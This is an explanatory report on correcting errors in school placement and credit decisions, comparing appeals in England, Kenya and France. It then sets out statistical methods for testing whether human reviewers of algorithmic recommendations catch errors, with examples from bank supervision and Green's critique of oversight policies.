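| Add a seat at Hill and refill Lake's seat | Hill | Hill | Lake |
| Give Amina priority next year | Lake, then Hill if a seat comes free | Hill | Mill |

A rerun produces the result the rules required. It also takes away Ben's place at Hill, although he did nothing wrong and may have turned down another school because he was offered it.

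If Hill adds a seat, Amina gets in and Ben keeps his place. If the authority then offers Amina's old seat at Lake to Chloe, Chloe benefits from an error that never harmed her, and Mill has no pupils. Adding one seat usually costs little, but if a fault had kept 30 children out of Hill, the school might need another classroom and teacher.

Giving Amina priority next year is the easiest remedy for the authority but the least useful to her, because her year group at Hill will still be full unless somebody leaves. If she were applying to a university course with a new intake every autumn, priority could get her in, but she would lose a year and take the place of an applicant who had no part in the mistake.

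When a single error is discovered after offers go out, the extra seat seems the best remedy because it repairs the harm to Amina without harming another child. A rerun is easier to defend if the authority finds the error within a day or two, or if too many children lost places for the schools to fit them all in.

### Mistakes, exceptions and objections

Families can complain that the data was wrong, their case is unusual or the rule is unfair, as applicants can when they are refused credit. Families can also complain that the school match was run incorrectly.

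| Complaint | Example | Evidence needed | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the data | The clerk entered 75 instead of 90 | The original exam record | The data and, if it made a difference, the child's place |
| Error in running the match | The score is right, but the program gave Hill's seat to Ben | The program's records and a rerun | The places of all the children affected, including those who did not appeal |
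| Exceptional circumstance | Amina really did score 75, in the week her father died | Evidence from outside the record, such as earlier school reports | Possibly this child's place, at the reviewer's discretion |
| Objection to the criteria | Chloe's parents think schools should not select by exam score | Arguments about law and policy | The rules for everyone, usually from next year |

A reviewer who finds a data entry error should check whether the clerk who made it also entered other scores. Appeals based on exceptional circumstances are harder to judge because no record contains the right answer, and two reasonable reviewers could disagree about how much a bereavement should count.

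### England's appeal panels

Parents in England can appeal against a refusal by any school they applied to. The *School Admission Appeals Code 2022* requires that the members of the panel hearing the appeal had no part in the original decision. An officer presents the case for the refusal and answers questions, and the family has the right to speak. The panel must give written reasons, normally within five school days. If it decides the school should admit the child, its decision is binding.

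In the first stage, the panel checks whether the admission rules were lawful and whether the authority applied them correctly and impartially. If a mistake cost the child a place, the panel must normally uphold the appeal. Amina would win at this stage. Chloe would not, because she would have gone to Mill even without the mistake. The panel must also uphold an appeal if admitting more children would not harm the school's teaching or use of resources. To prove harm, the school must show more than that it has filled its published number of places. It might show, for example, how another pupil would affect class sizes.

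If the appeal fails at the first stage, the panel weighs the harm that admitting the child would do to the school against the family's case. It must consider why the family wants this school, including what the school offers that the allocated one does not. It may compare families' cases at this stage only if the school cannot admit every child whose case would succeed. The panel then upholds the strongest cases.

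The panel must also move to this second stage when several children have missed out on a place because of a mistake and admitting them all would seriously harm the school. Some children can therefore prove that a mistake kept them out and still not get a place.

In England, the remedy for a successful appeal is in effect an extra seat. The panel can only uphold or dismiss Amina's appeal, and it does not decide whether Ben keeps his place.

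Panels heard 34,711 appeals about places for autumn 2025 and upheld 6,414 of them, or 18.5%, according to the Department for Education's *Admission appeals in England* (2026). At secondary schools they upheld 19.5% of 27,084 appeals, compared with 26.3% in the figures for 2016. Parents lodged about 34,800 secondary appeals, so more than a fifth never reached a panel. Some families withdraw because their child gets a place from the waiting list.

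A family can win an appeal without anyone having made a mistake, so the success rate does not measure how often mistakes happen. Comparing infant classes with older ones gives a rough idea of how many successful appeals involve a mistake. The law limits infant classes to 30 pupils per teacher, with few exceptions. When a child is refused a place because of that limit, a panel can admit the child only if the class would stay within it, if the authority broke or misapplied the rules and the child would otherwise have got a place, or if no reasonable authority would have refused. Panels upheld 8.1% of infant appeals and 26.4% of appeals for older primary classes. Rochdale Council's *Primary school admission appeals* gives a success rate of 1.67% for reception, the first year of school. Mistakes therefore probably explain a minority of the successful appeals in older year groups, though those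 classes may also have more room.

Success rates also vary by region. In the North East, 32.7% of secondary appeals succeeded, compared with 8.3% in London, where panels in the borough of Haringey rejected all 65 they heard. London's lower rate may be due to fuller schools, stricter panels or weaker cases from parents, but the success rates alone don't show which.

In England, parents appealing for a place at a grammar school, which selects by ability, may argue exceptional circumstances, such as their child doing badly on the day of the entrance test. The panel then needs evidence that the child is able enough, for example school reports or a letter from the current school. It may not set its own test. Some grammar schools hold a "local review" of such cases before places are allocated. If the parents later appeal, the panel examines only whether that review was fair, consistent and objective.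 If there is no evidence that it was, the panel is not limited to that question.

About 71% of appeals concern academies, state-funded schools that are independent of the local council. The Department for Education's *Academies admission appeals complaints review* (2026) advises panels and their clerks on following the code, based on complaints about how academies handled appeals.

### Kenya's review over Christmas

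In December 2025, Kenya placed its first pupils in Grade 10 of the new senior schools. Kenyans.co.ke's *Govt Outlines School Replacement Process for Grade 10 Learners* reports that 1,130,459 pupils had sat the assessment at the end of junior school, and that the ministry promised placement would be fully automated.

Kenya released its Grade 10 placement results on 19 December, and families could ask for a review from 23 December. The Ministry of Education's *Grade 10 Placement Update* (2025) states that the ministry received 355,457 applications, up to four per pupil, and finished processing them on 29 December. It approved applications by 211,636 pupils and refused most of the others because the chosen school did not offer the pupil's subjects or had no room. Alliance High School, Kenya High School and Mangu High School each had up to 20,000 applications for an average of 500 places.

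The total counts applications, but the number of successes counts pupils. The success rate among pupils was therefore 60% only if each pupil applied once, and it was higher if many applied several times. Daily Nation's *Senior school chaos* reports that 143,821 pupils had their requests rejected, but that figure is the total minus the successes, so it also mixes applications with pupils.

Nearly a fifth of all the Kenyan pupils changed their placement through the review. In England, successful secondary appeals amounted to about 0.7% of admissions. The Kenyan review therefore looks more like a second round of allocation than an appeal. Spending five minutes on each application would have taken almost 30,000 hours, and the review took place in a week that included Christmas. A computer could check both of the main reasons for refusal, subjects and capacity, and probably did most of the reviewing.

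The review was less suited to faults in the placement itself. Parents told the Daily Nation that the school named in a text message differed from the one in the admission letter. One child had a place at Starehe Boys Centre and then at a school in Ngong. Another, whose family lives in Kirinyaga, went from Starehe Girls Centre to a day school in Kisii, on the other side of the country. Whether these changes were faults or late corrections, the families saw one place replaced by another, as Ben would in a rerun. With term about to start on 12 January, a ministry officer told parents to write to the principal secretary and enclose copies of their identity card and the child's birth certificate.

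Objecting to the criteria was harder still. *How Grade 10 placement went wrong* (Nyaundi, 2026) reports that the ministry divided places between areas using a formula based on population, poverty, income, land area and an equal share for each area. It did not publish the weights, so a family could not tell whether the formula had put their child at a disadvantage. The principal secretary, Julius Bitok, said that every pupil had gone to a school on their list, although some junior school heads had filled in the list without asking the family. But according to the ministry's own statement, only 88% of placements matched original or revised choices, which leaves more than 130,000 pupils whose placements did not.

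Capital FM (2026) reports that the ministry opened a second window from 6 to 9 January for families with "legitimate and verifiable grounds". Bitok had described a different purpose, according to The Star (2025), which was to let pupils apply to schools that had attracted too few students, including some in remote areas. This would do little for a family with a strong reason for wanting a school that was already full.

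Kenya could approve so many requests because its secondary schools had room. In the Parliament of Kenya's *Senate Hansard* (2026), the education secretary, Julius Ogamba, explains that a change of curriculum had left them without one year group. They had 2.4 million vacancies for 1.13 million pupils, and many schools took more pupils than they had planned. As a result, 330 schools got no Grade 10 pupils and about 2,400 got fewer than 20. One senator said that pupils at some of the big schools were sleeping in dining halls. Another asked what would happen in 2027, when those schools would already be full, and Ogamba said the ministry had not yet decided. These are the problems of the extra seat on a national scale, with crowding at schools like Hill and empty classrooms at schools like Mill.

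### Parcoursup's criteria and commissions

France assigns places in higher education through Parcoursup, a national platform. *Mission flash sur Parcoursup* (Courbon and Gumbs, 2026) reports that about 980,000 people applied to nearly 25,000 courses in 2025. Each university sets its own criteria for examining applications and may use an algorithm to help. The law allowed it to keep that algorithm secret to protect its teaching staff's deliberations. A students' union, the Union nationale des étudiants de France, argued that this secrecy was unconstitutional, partly because it left applicants without the means to challenge a refusal.

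The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) upheld the law on the condition that, after each admission round, every institution publishes the criteria it used and the extent to which it relied on algorithms. A rejected applicant can also ask for the criteria, their weights and the academic reasons for the decision, and can challenge the refusal in an administrative court. The judges noted that a university cannot base a decision on an algorithm alone, because a commission and then the university's head must assess the merits of the application.

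This is more than Kenyan parents got, but the timing limits its value. Before they apply, applicants can see the general criteria and the skills a course expects, but they can see the detailed weights only after a refusal. The published reports mainly help next year's applicants and anyone who wants to object to the criteria themselves. Courses publish more than 11,000 of these reports a year, according to a ministerial answer to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mardi 10 février 2026* (2026), a speaker said that many families still do not understand why a course refused their child, and cited a 2022 survey in which only 28% of users thought the procedure fair.

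Applicants with no offer can ask a regional commission, the *commission d'accès à l'enseignement supérieur*, to help them find a place on another course. The commission does not reconsider the refusal. In 2026, school pupils could request its help through their online file from 1 July (Parcoursup, *Lettre d'information #8*, 2026).

According to official figures, the commissions helped 22,235 applicants in 2025, and only 38 school-leavers among them still had no solution in late September (Parcoursup, 2026). However, a "solution" may be a course the applicant never wanted, and the count of 38 leaves out everyone who did not ask the commissions for help.

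Many applicants without an offer had not asked a commission for help by July 2026. Le Monde (2026) calculated that 163,372 applicants had no offer when the main round ended on 11 July. Nearly 37,000 of them had left the platform and 126,652 were still waiting. The lecturers' union SNESUP-FSU (2026) points out that only 6,547 had turned to a commission, about 5% of those still waiting. That figure is correct, but the commissions had been open to school pupils for only ten days. Many applicants also find a place by themselves in the later round, in which 83,000 people received offers in 2025.

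### Who appeals and how much discretion to allow

There is little evidence on which families appeal. England's annual figures break appeals down by school type, age group and area, but not by parents' income or education, so they cannot show whether better-off families appeal or win more often. The figures do suggest that most families who miss their first preference do not appeal. About 16% of secondary applicants missed their first preference for September 2026, while appeals lodged for the previous autumn equalled 4.7% of admissions.

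French figures suggest that inviting people to ask for help affects who asks. School pupils made up about half of the applicants without an offer. In the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur's *Tableau de bord* (2026) for 11 July, they made up 88% of the people who had asked a commission for help (5,781 of 6,547). Most of the others were students who wanted to change course. The ministry directs the service mainly at school pupils and shows them the button, which probably explains much of the gap.

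England's rules give families a strong reason to appeal, because a panel is not allowed to consider where a child stands on the school's waiting list or whether families higher up have appealed. A child who is fifteenth on the list can therefore get in on appeal while the first child, whose parents did not know they could appeal or could not face a hearing, stays out. The rule is defensible because the list follows the school's ordinary criteria, and a second-stage appeal concerns reasons those criteria leave out. But the first child may have equally good reasons that the panel did not hear.

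Kenya tried to remove this kind of advantage. Under the old system, parents went from school to school looking for unclaimed places, which principals filled at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Stakeholders seek clarity after midnight results*. That must have favoured parents with time, bus fare and contacts. The new system sent every request through the pupil's junior school, so parents depended on its head and a website, and neither was reliable. Willy Kuria, the chair of the national association of secondary school heads, could not get a review for his own child because of faults in the system, the Daily Nation reports. In January the ministry let senior school heads submit requests again.

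The best argument for discretion is that no list of criteria can cover every case. A formula that ignores travel may assign a Nairobi boy to a day school in Kisii, and someone has to be able to see that this is absurd. A ban on discretion would leave such children without a remedy and not stop confident parents from looking for an unofficial one.

Discretion favours persistent families less when an authority uses it before matching children to schools. The local reviews at some English grammar schools work this way. Children who pass compete for places alongside everyone else, so no child has to lose an offer or join a full class. An authority could ask about exceptional circumstances on every application form and let teachers and social workers answer for families who don't. Officials could judge the answers without knowing which school the child wants. Families should not need to appeal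 errors in the data or the match, since rerunning the match identifies every child who lost a place. They would still need a later appeal for facts that arise after the deadline, such as a move in August to escape violence.

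## Testing whether the review works

England's appeal figures don't measure how often schools make mistakes, because families also win appeals for other reasons. Similarly, the override rate measures how often reviewers change a recommendation, but not how often they are right to do so.

### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose a system recommends approval or refusal for each of 10,000 applicants, and 800 of its recommendations are wrong. Two teams of reviewers each check all 10,000 recommendations and override 500, or 5%.

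| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 160 | 400 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 340 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 160 ÷ 800 = 20% | 400 ÷ 800 = 50% |
| False override rate | 340 ÷ 9,200 = 3.7% | 100 ÷ 9,200 = 1.1% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 980 | 500 |

The first team increases the number of wrong decisions by 180 and the second reduces it by 300, but a manager who sees only the 5% figure cannot tell the two teams apart.

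The first team is more than five times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a right one, but its review still adds errors. The system makes 11.5 right recommendations for every wrong one, so review reduces errors only if the catch rate is more than 11.5 times the false override rate. If *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, the required ratio is (1 − *w*) / *w*. It rises to 49 when the system is wrong only 2% of the time, so a review that once reduced errors can start adding them after the lender buys a more accurate model.

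Telling the first team to override more would not help. Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring of an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. In signal detection theory, *d′* measures how well people distinguish wrong recommendations from right ones, separately from how readily they object. The standard formula is *d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false override rate), where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The first team's *d′* is about 0.9 and the second's about 2.3. If the first team overrode enough recommendations to catch half the errors, without getting better at recognising them, its false override rate would rise to about 17%. It would then correct 400 recommendations and wrongly override nearly 1,600.

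These figures count every error equally. If a default costs a lender ten times as much as losing a good customer, as assumed earlier, the ranking of the two teams can reverse.

| What the override did | Value to the lender | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused someone who would have defaulted | +10 | 110 | 0 |
| Approved someone who repaid | +1 | 50 | 400 |
| Approved someone who defaulted | −10 | 0 | 60 |
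| Refused someone who would have repaid | −1 | 340 | 40 |
| Total value | | +810 | −240 |

The first team now saves the lender money, while the second costs it money. But these figures cover only the lender's costs. Each of the 340 good customers whom the first team turned away counts as one unit, however much they needed the loan. A lender should also report the unweighted rates, separately for approvals and refusals.

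### Seeded cases

Seeded cases are test files with a known right answer, placed among real ones to measure the catch rate directly. For 95% confidence, the number of seeded errors needed is 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*², where *p* is the catch rate and *m* is the margin of error. This number is largest when the catch rate is 50%, where a margin of 10 percentage points requires 96 seeded errors. If reviewers catch 48 of them, the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%. If four reviewers see 24 each, the margin for each reviewer is about 20 points, which is too wide to rank them.

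Measuring the false override rate requires far more cases because the rate is so low. Estimating a rate of about 3% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,100 correct recommendations, so seeding is a poor way to measure it.

An error planted to test reviewers must be provable from the file. For example, a lender could add debts listed under a different date of birth, or mark a debt as unpaid when a bank statement in the file shows the payment. This tests whether reviewers notice faulty data, but not whether they can improve a forecast based on accurate data, since no document in the file can prove that forecast wrong. Old loans with known outcomes help a little, but a single default does not show that approving the loan was a mistake.

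Seeding also works badly where reviewers interview people, because nobody answers when they call a fictional applicant. The organisation should tell reviewers that some cases are seeded, but not which ones, and must remove each one before it triggers a letter or a credit enquiry. At half an hour per file, 96 seeded cases take 48 hours that reviewers could have spent on real applicants. If seeded cases make up 2% of 1,000 reviews a month, getting through all 96 takes about five months.

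### Blind second review

The best way to check overrides is a blind second review, in which another person decides a real case without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. The first team's overrides were right 32% of the time, compared with 80% for the second team's. A random sample of 96 overrides is enough to distinguish the two teams. When each case has only two possible outcomes, the share of overrides that are right also gives the net effect on errors. If 32% of 500 overrides are right, they correct 160 errors and introduce 340, a net increase of 180.

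This works only if the second reviewer is accurate. If the second reviewer were wrong in a quarter of cases, independently of the first, the measured shares would be 41% and 65% instead of 32% and 80%, making a bad team look better than it is and a good team look worse. A third person can settle disagreements, but reviewers who read the same false data may all agree on the wrong answer.

The sample should include accepted recommendations, partly so that the second reviewer cannot guess that every file contains an override. But measuring the catch rate this way would take a large sample. Each team accepted 9,500 recommendations, of which 6.7% were wrong for the first team and 4.2% for the second. A sample of 100 from each team would contain about seven errors for the first and four for the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Seeded errors and blind review of overrides therefore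 work best together.

A second review exposes someone's finances or school record to another employee, so the lender or school should limit access to what the review requires. If the review reveals an error in a live case, the lender or school has to correct the decision as well as record the result.

### Approving some refused applicants at random

Neither method shows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If a lender's staff refuse many applicants who score above the cut-off, FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* suggests that the lender consider approving a small portion of them and watching how they perform.

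Suppose reviewers refuse 1,000 such people, and the lender approves 200 of them at random. Other borrowers with similar scores default 8% of the time. If 16 of the 200 (8%) default, the reviewers were refusing people who were no riskier than those borrowers. If 30 (15%) default, the reviewers had noticed a risk that the score missed. At the ten-to-one cost ratio, the lender should refuse anyone with a default risk above about 9%, so refusals at 15% would be justified on average. The selection has to be random because if staff pick the most promising files, fewer of those borrowers will default and the reviewers will look too strict.

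The lender can start checking results before every loan ends. According to *Credit Card Lending*, an examiners' handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, the results of many scoring models take 24 to 36 months to appear. But banks can compare new loans with earlier ones sooner, after three, six or nine months, using milder signs of trouble such as payments 60 days late.

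Some of the people approved for the test will default, which can damage their finances for years. The lender should keep the loans small, exclude anyone whose documents show that the payments are unaffordable, and decide in advance how many defaults will end the test. In the EU, Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive permits a loan only if the lender's assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay. That rules out a lottery among all refused applicants, but may allow one among those on whom the model and the reviewer disagree.

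### Following successful appeals

When an applicant wins an appeal after a reviewer had confirmed the refusal, the organisation should find out why the reviewer missed the problem. The reviewer failed if the evidence was already in the file, but not if the applicant supplied it only on appeal. The lender can then track whether the loan is repaid, and a college can track the student's grades.

Successful appeals are easy to study and require no experiment on anyone, but they cannot be used to calculate a catch rate because most people who receive a wrong decision never appeal. They are most useful as material for seeded cases. If three applicants win appeals because the software misread a settled debt, the next batch of test files should include settled debts.

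### What replaces repayment in education

Schools and colleges have no single outcome like repayment, so the right comparison depends on the decision.

| Decision | Compare it with | Available | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam or essay mark | Marks from a panel that has not seen the earlier marks | Within weeks | Experts can share the same habits |
| Course placement | Results in the college-level course | After a term | Students in the remedial course have no such result |
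| Selective admission | Later grades and completion | After years | Nobody observes how rejected applicants would have done |
| School match | A rerun with verified scores and addresses | Within days | Shows nothing about exceptional circumstances |
| Exceptional circumstances | A second panel's decision on the same file | Within weeks | Measures consistency, not correctness |

For course placement, a college can fill the gap by placing a random share of borderline students in the higher course. The New York trial suggests that this is more acceptable than moving students down at random, since students moved up usually gained. The college should still offer them tutoring and an easy way to change course. A child's later success doesn't show whether a school-place appeal was decided correctly, because a pupil who thrives at a school may have had a weaker claim to the place than the pupil who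 missed it.

### How bank supervisors treat overrides

Bank supervisors have for decades monitored both high-side overrides (refusing applicants who score above the cut-off) and low-side overrides (approving applicants who score below it). Under the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), examiners review the number and types of overrides, check that managers read the override reports, and assess whether overrides have affected the quality of the bank's loans. The manual allows for a temporary rise in overrides while staff learn to trust a new system.

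The OCC describes a useful test for low-side overrides: compare their default rate with that of borrowers who only just passed. If staff are choosing well, the applicants they approve below the cut-off should default less often than those just above it. In the handbook's sample report, the cut-off appears to be 650. In the band just above it, 5% of loans go bad. In the band just below, where staff approved 60 applicants, 8% do, so those approvals look like poor choices on average. The report also lists 110 people refused above the apparent cut-off, but it cannot show how they would have performed.

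Banks typically break overrides down by reason, score band, sales channel and analyst, and set limits on both types. The OCC warns that excessive overrides may indicate illegal discrimination. It also treats overrides as evidence about the model, because staff may be using important information that the model leaves out. The rulebook of the United Arab Emirates' central bank, the CBUAE, goes further and requires banks to recalibrate or replace a model that staff override often and by large amounts.

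The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, has rules for banks that use their own risk ratings to calculate capital requirements. These banks must identify overrides and track their performance separately. They also need written guidance on combining a model's result with human judgment, and their reviews should concentrate on the model's known weaknesses. These rules protect the bank's solvency, so a bank could satisfy them and still turn away many people who would have repaid.

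American guidance on models became less demanding in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, replaced guidance from 2011. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, excludes generative AI, and does not mention overrides. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the change and withdrew a 1997 bulletin that listed excessive overrides among the problems OCC examiners had found. The credit card handbook is not on the list of withdrawn documents, but it still cites some of them.

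The new guidance's idea of "effective challenge" is useful for testing human review. It means criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. The manager who hired and trained the reviewers should therefore not be the only person to grade them.

### The Earnest settlement

On 10 July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

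The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Assurance of Discontinuance* that Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions to its models' recommendations, but that in practice, until 2018, underwriters could override the models on both approval and price. The office also alleges that Earnest had no written policy on how to make exceptions and did not routinely record them. A five-page appendix listed factors to consider but did not explain how to weigh them. An underwriter could give better terms to someone who worked at a top law firm, and some applicants with similar finances got different results.

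The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, meaning worse results for a protected group, or checked its underwriters' decisions for the same problem. Earnest had trained one model on arbitrary human choices of variables and designed another at least partly to replicate earlier decisions. This makes a review harder to test, because reviewers' agreement with a model that learned from them may only show that both make the same mistakes.

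Under the settlement, Earnest must annually test its models for compliance with fair lending law and assess its underwriters' decisions. It must have controls to ensure that overrides do not discriminate, and keep records of human decisions for at least four years. For each application, it must store the data used, the model's prediction, how Earnest used that prediction, the outcome and, where it made a loan, any late payments or default.

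The settlement does not require Earnest to measure whether overrides are accurate, but a lender with these records could do much of that work. It would also need the recorded reasons for its decisions to be true. Earnest's staff allegedly had to choose reasons for refusals from a menu that lacked some of the real ones, so counting the reasons in its files would have been misleading.

### Warning signs between tests

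Full tests are slow, so an organisation should also watch its routine records. Each of these signs can have an innocent cause.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides | The system is very accurate on these cases | Catch rate on seeded errors |
| Very short reviews | The cases are simple | Whether reviewers opened the documents, and whether they missed more errors in short reviews |
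| Overrides concentrated in one group of applicants | The model lacks information about that group | The direction of the overrides, and a blind second review within the group |
| Successful appeals never lead to a change in the model | Each appeal concerned a unique circumstance | Whether several appeals had the same cause, and who decided to leave the model alone |

When the system's error rate is known, a long run of acceptances can show conclusively that a reviewer is missing errors. If 8% of recommendations are wrong and a reviewer accepts 300 in a row, the reviewer has probably let through about 24 errors. Short reviews are another warning sign. Gaube and colleagues list too little viewing time, poor screens and gaps in training among the things that stop people from detecting a problem.

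### Green's case for proof before use

All these tests can run after a system is in use, but Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that testing then is too late. Green, who co-wrote the loan experiment with Chen, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on such oversight. He concludes that the policies rely on people to provide oversight that most research suggests they cannot provide reliably.

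Governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its errors. Green considers finding errors harder than making the prediction, and doubts that training can fully solve the problem. He also finds these review policies contradictory because they call for both the consistency of rules and the flexibility of discretion. He reads a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling as allowing judges to use risk scores only if the scores did not alter their decisions, which would leave no reason to use them.

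Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight is itself harmful, because it makes a faulty system look safe and shifts blame. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The people who had chosen to buy and use the system escaped most of the criticism.

He therefore wants agencies to assume that oversight fails until they have evidence that it works. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm suits the decision. It would then test how people work with the algorithm in a laboratory, first with lay people to find problems quickly and then with practitioners. It would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Monitoring would continue after launch, including checks for racial disparities in overrides. An opinion piece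 in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, similarly called for mandatory randomised trials of oversight in high-risk uses. The Act as adopted does not require them.

Green's summary of the evidence is too pessimistic for some kinds of review. The child-welfare staff and the law students caught errors when they had records to check, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research overall as mixed. Mixed results are a reason to test, because nobody can tell in advance which result a particular bank or college will get. A small college may not be able to run a full trial, but it can give its advisers 96 old files with planted errors before the launch.

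The proposal also has a legal limit. A European lender that automates refusals on the basis of a contract must offer human intervention whether or not its reviewers pass a test. If they fail, the lender may have to retrain them or stop automating those refusals.

### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, defend human oversight for reasons that an accuracy test would miss. They argue that a person can answer for a decision, which an AI system cannot do because it has no legal personality. A person can also respond with empathy. In their example, a teacher talks to a student with poor results and learns that the student has a learning disability or has to care for siblings. The teacher can then offer more time, another form of assessment or extra support.

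The argument from unusual cases is partly about accuracy after all. If 20 applicants in 10,000 have circumstances that the form cannot record, correcting the decisions for all of them raises overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. An ordinary test would not detect that improvement, but the correction determines whether the man with the severance payment gets a loan. An organisation that values review for this reason should include such cases among its seeded files and measure accuracy on them separately.

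Appealing to accountability is a weaker reply to Green, because he argues that oversight makes the wrong person accountable. A reviewer with two minutes per file and no power to suspend the system can take the blame for an error they could not have prevented. Naming a responsible person improves accountability only if that person had real authority and the managers who chose the system also have to answer for it.

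The dignity argument for human review applies even when reviewers catch no errors. Green acknowledges research in which people found evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising, and a refused applicant may reasonably want someone to listen even if the answer stays the same. But a clerk who confirms the score without reading the applicant's letter has not listened. To check whether reviewers listen, an organisation can ask applicants whether they had a chance to explain, and compare a sample of letters with the replies to see whether reviewers answered the applicants' points.
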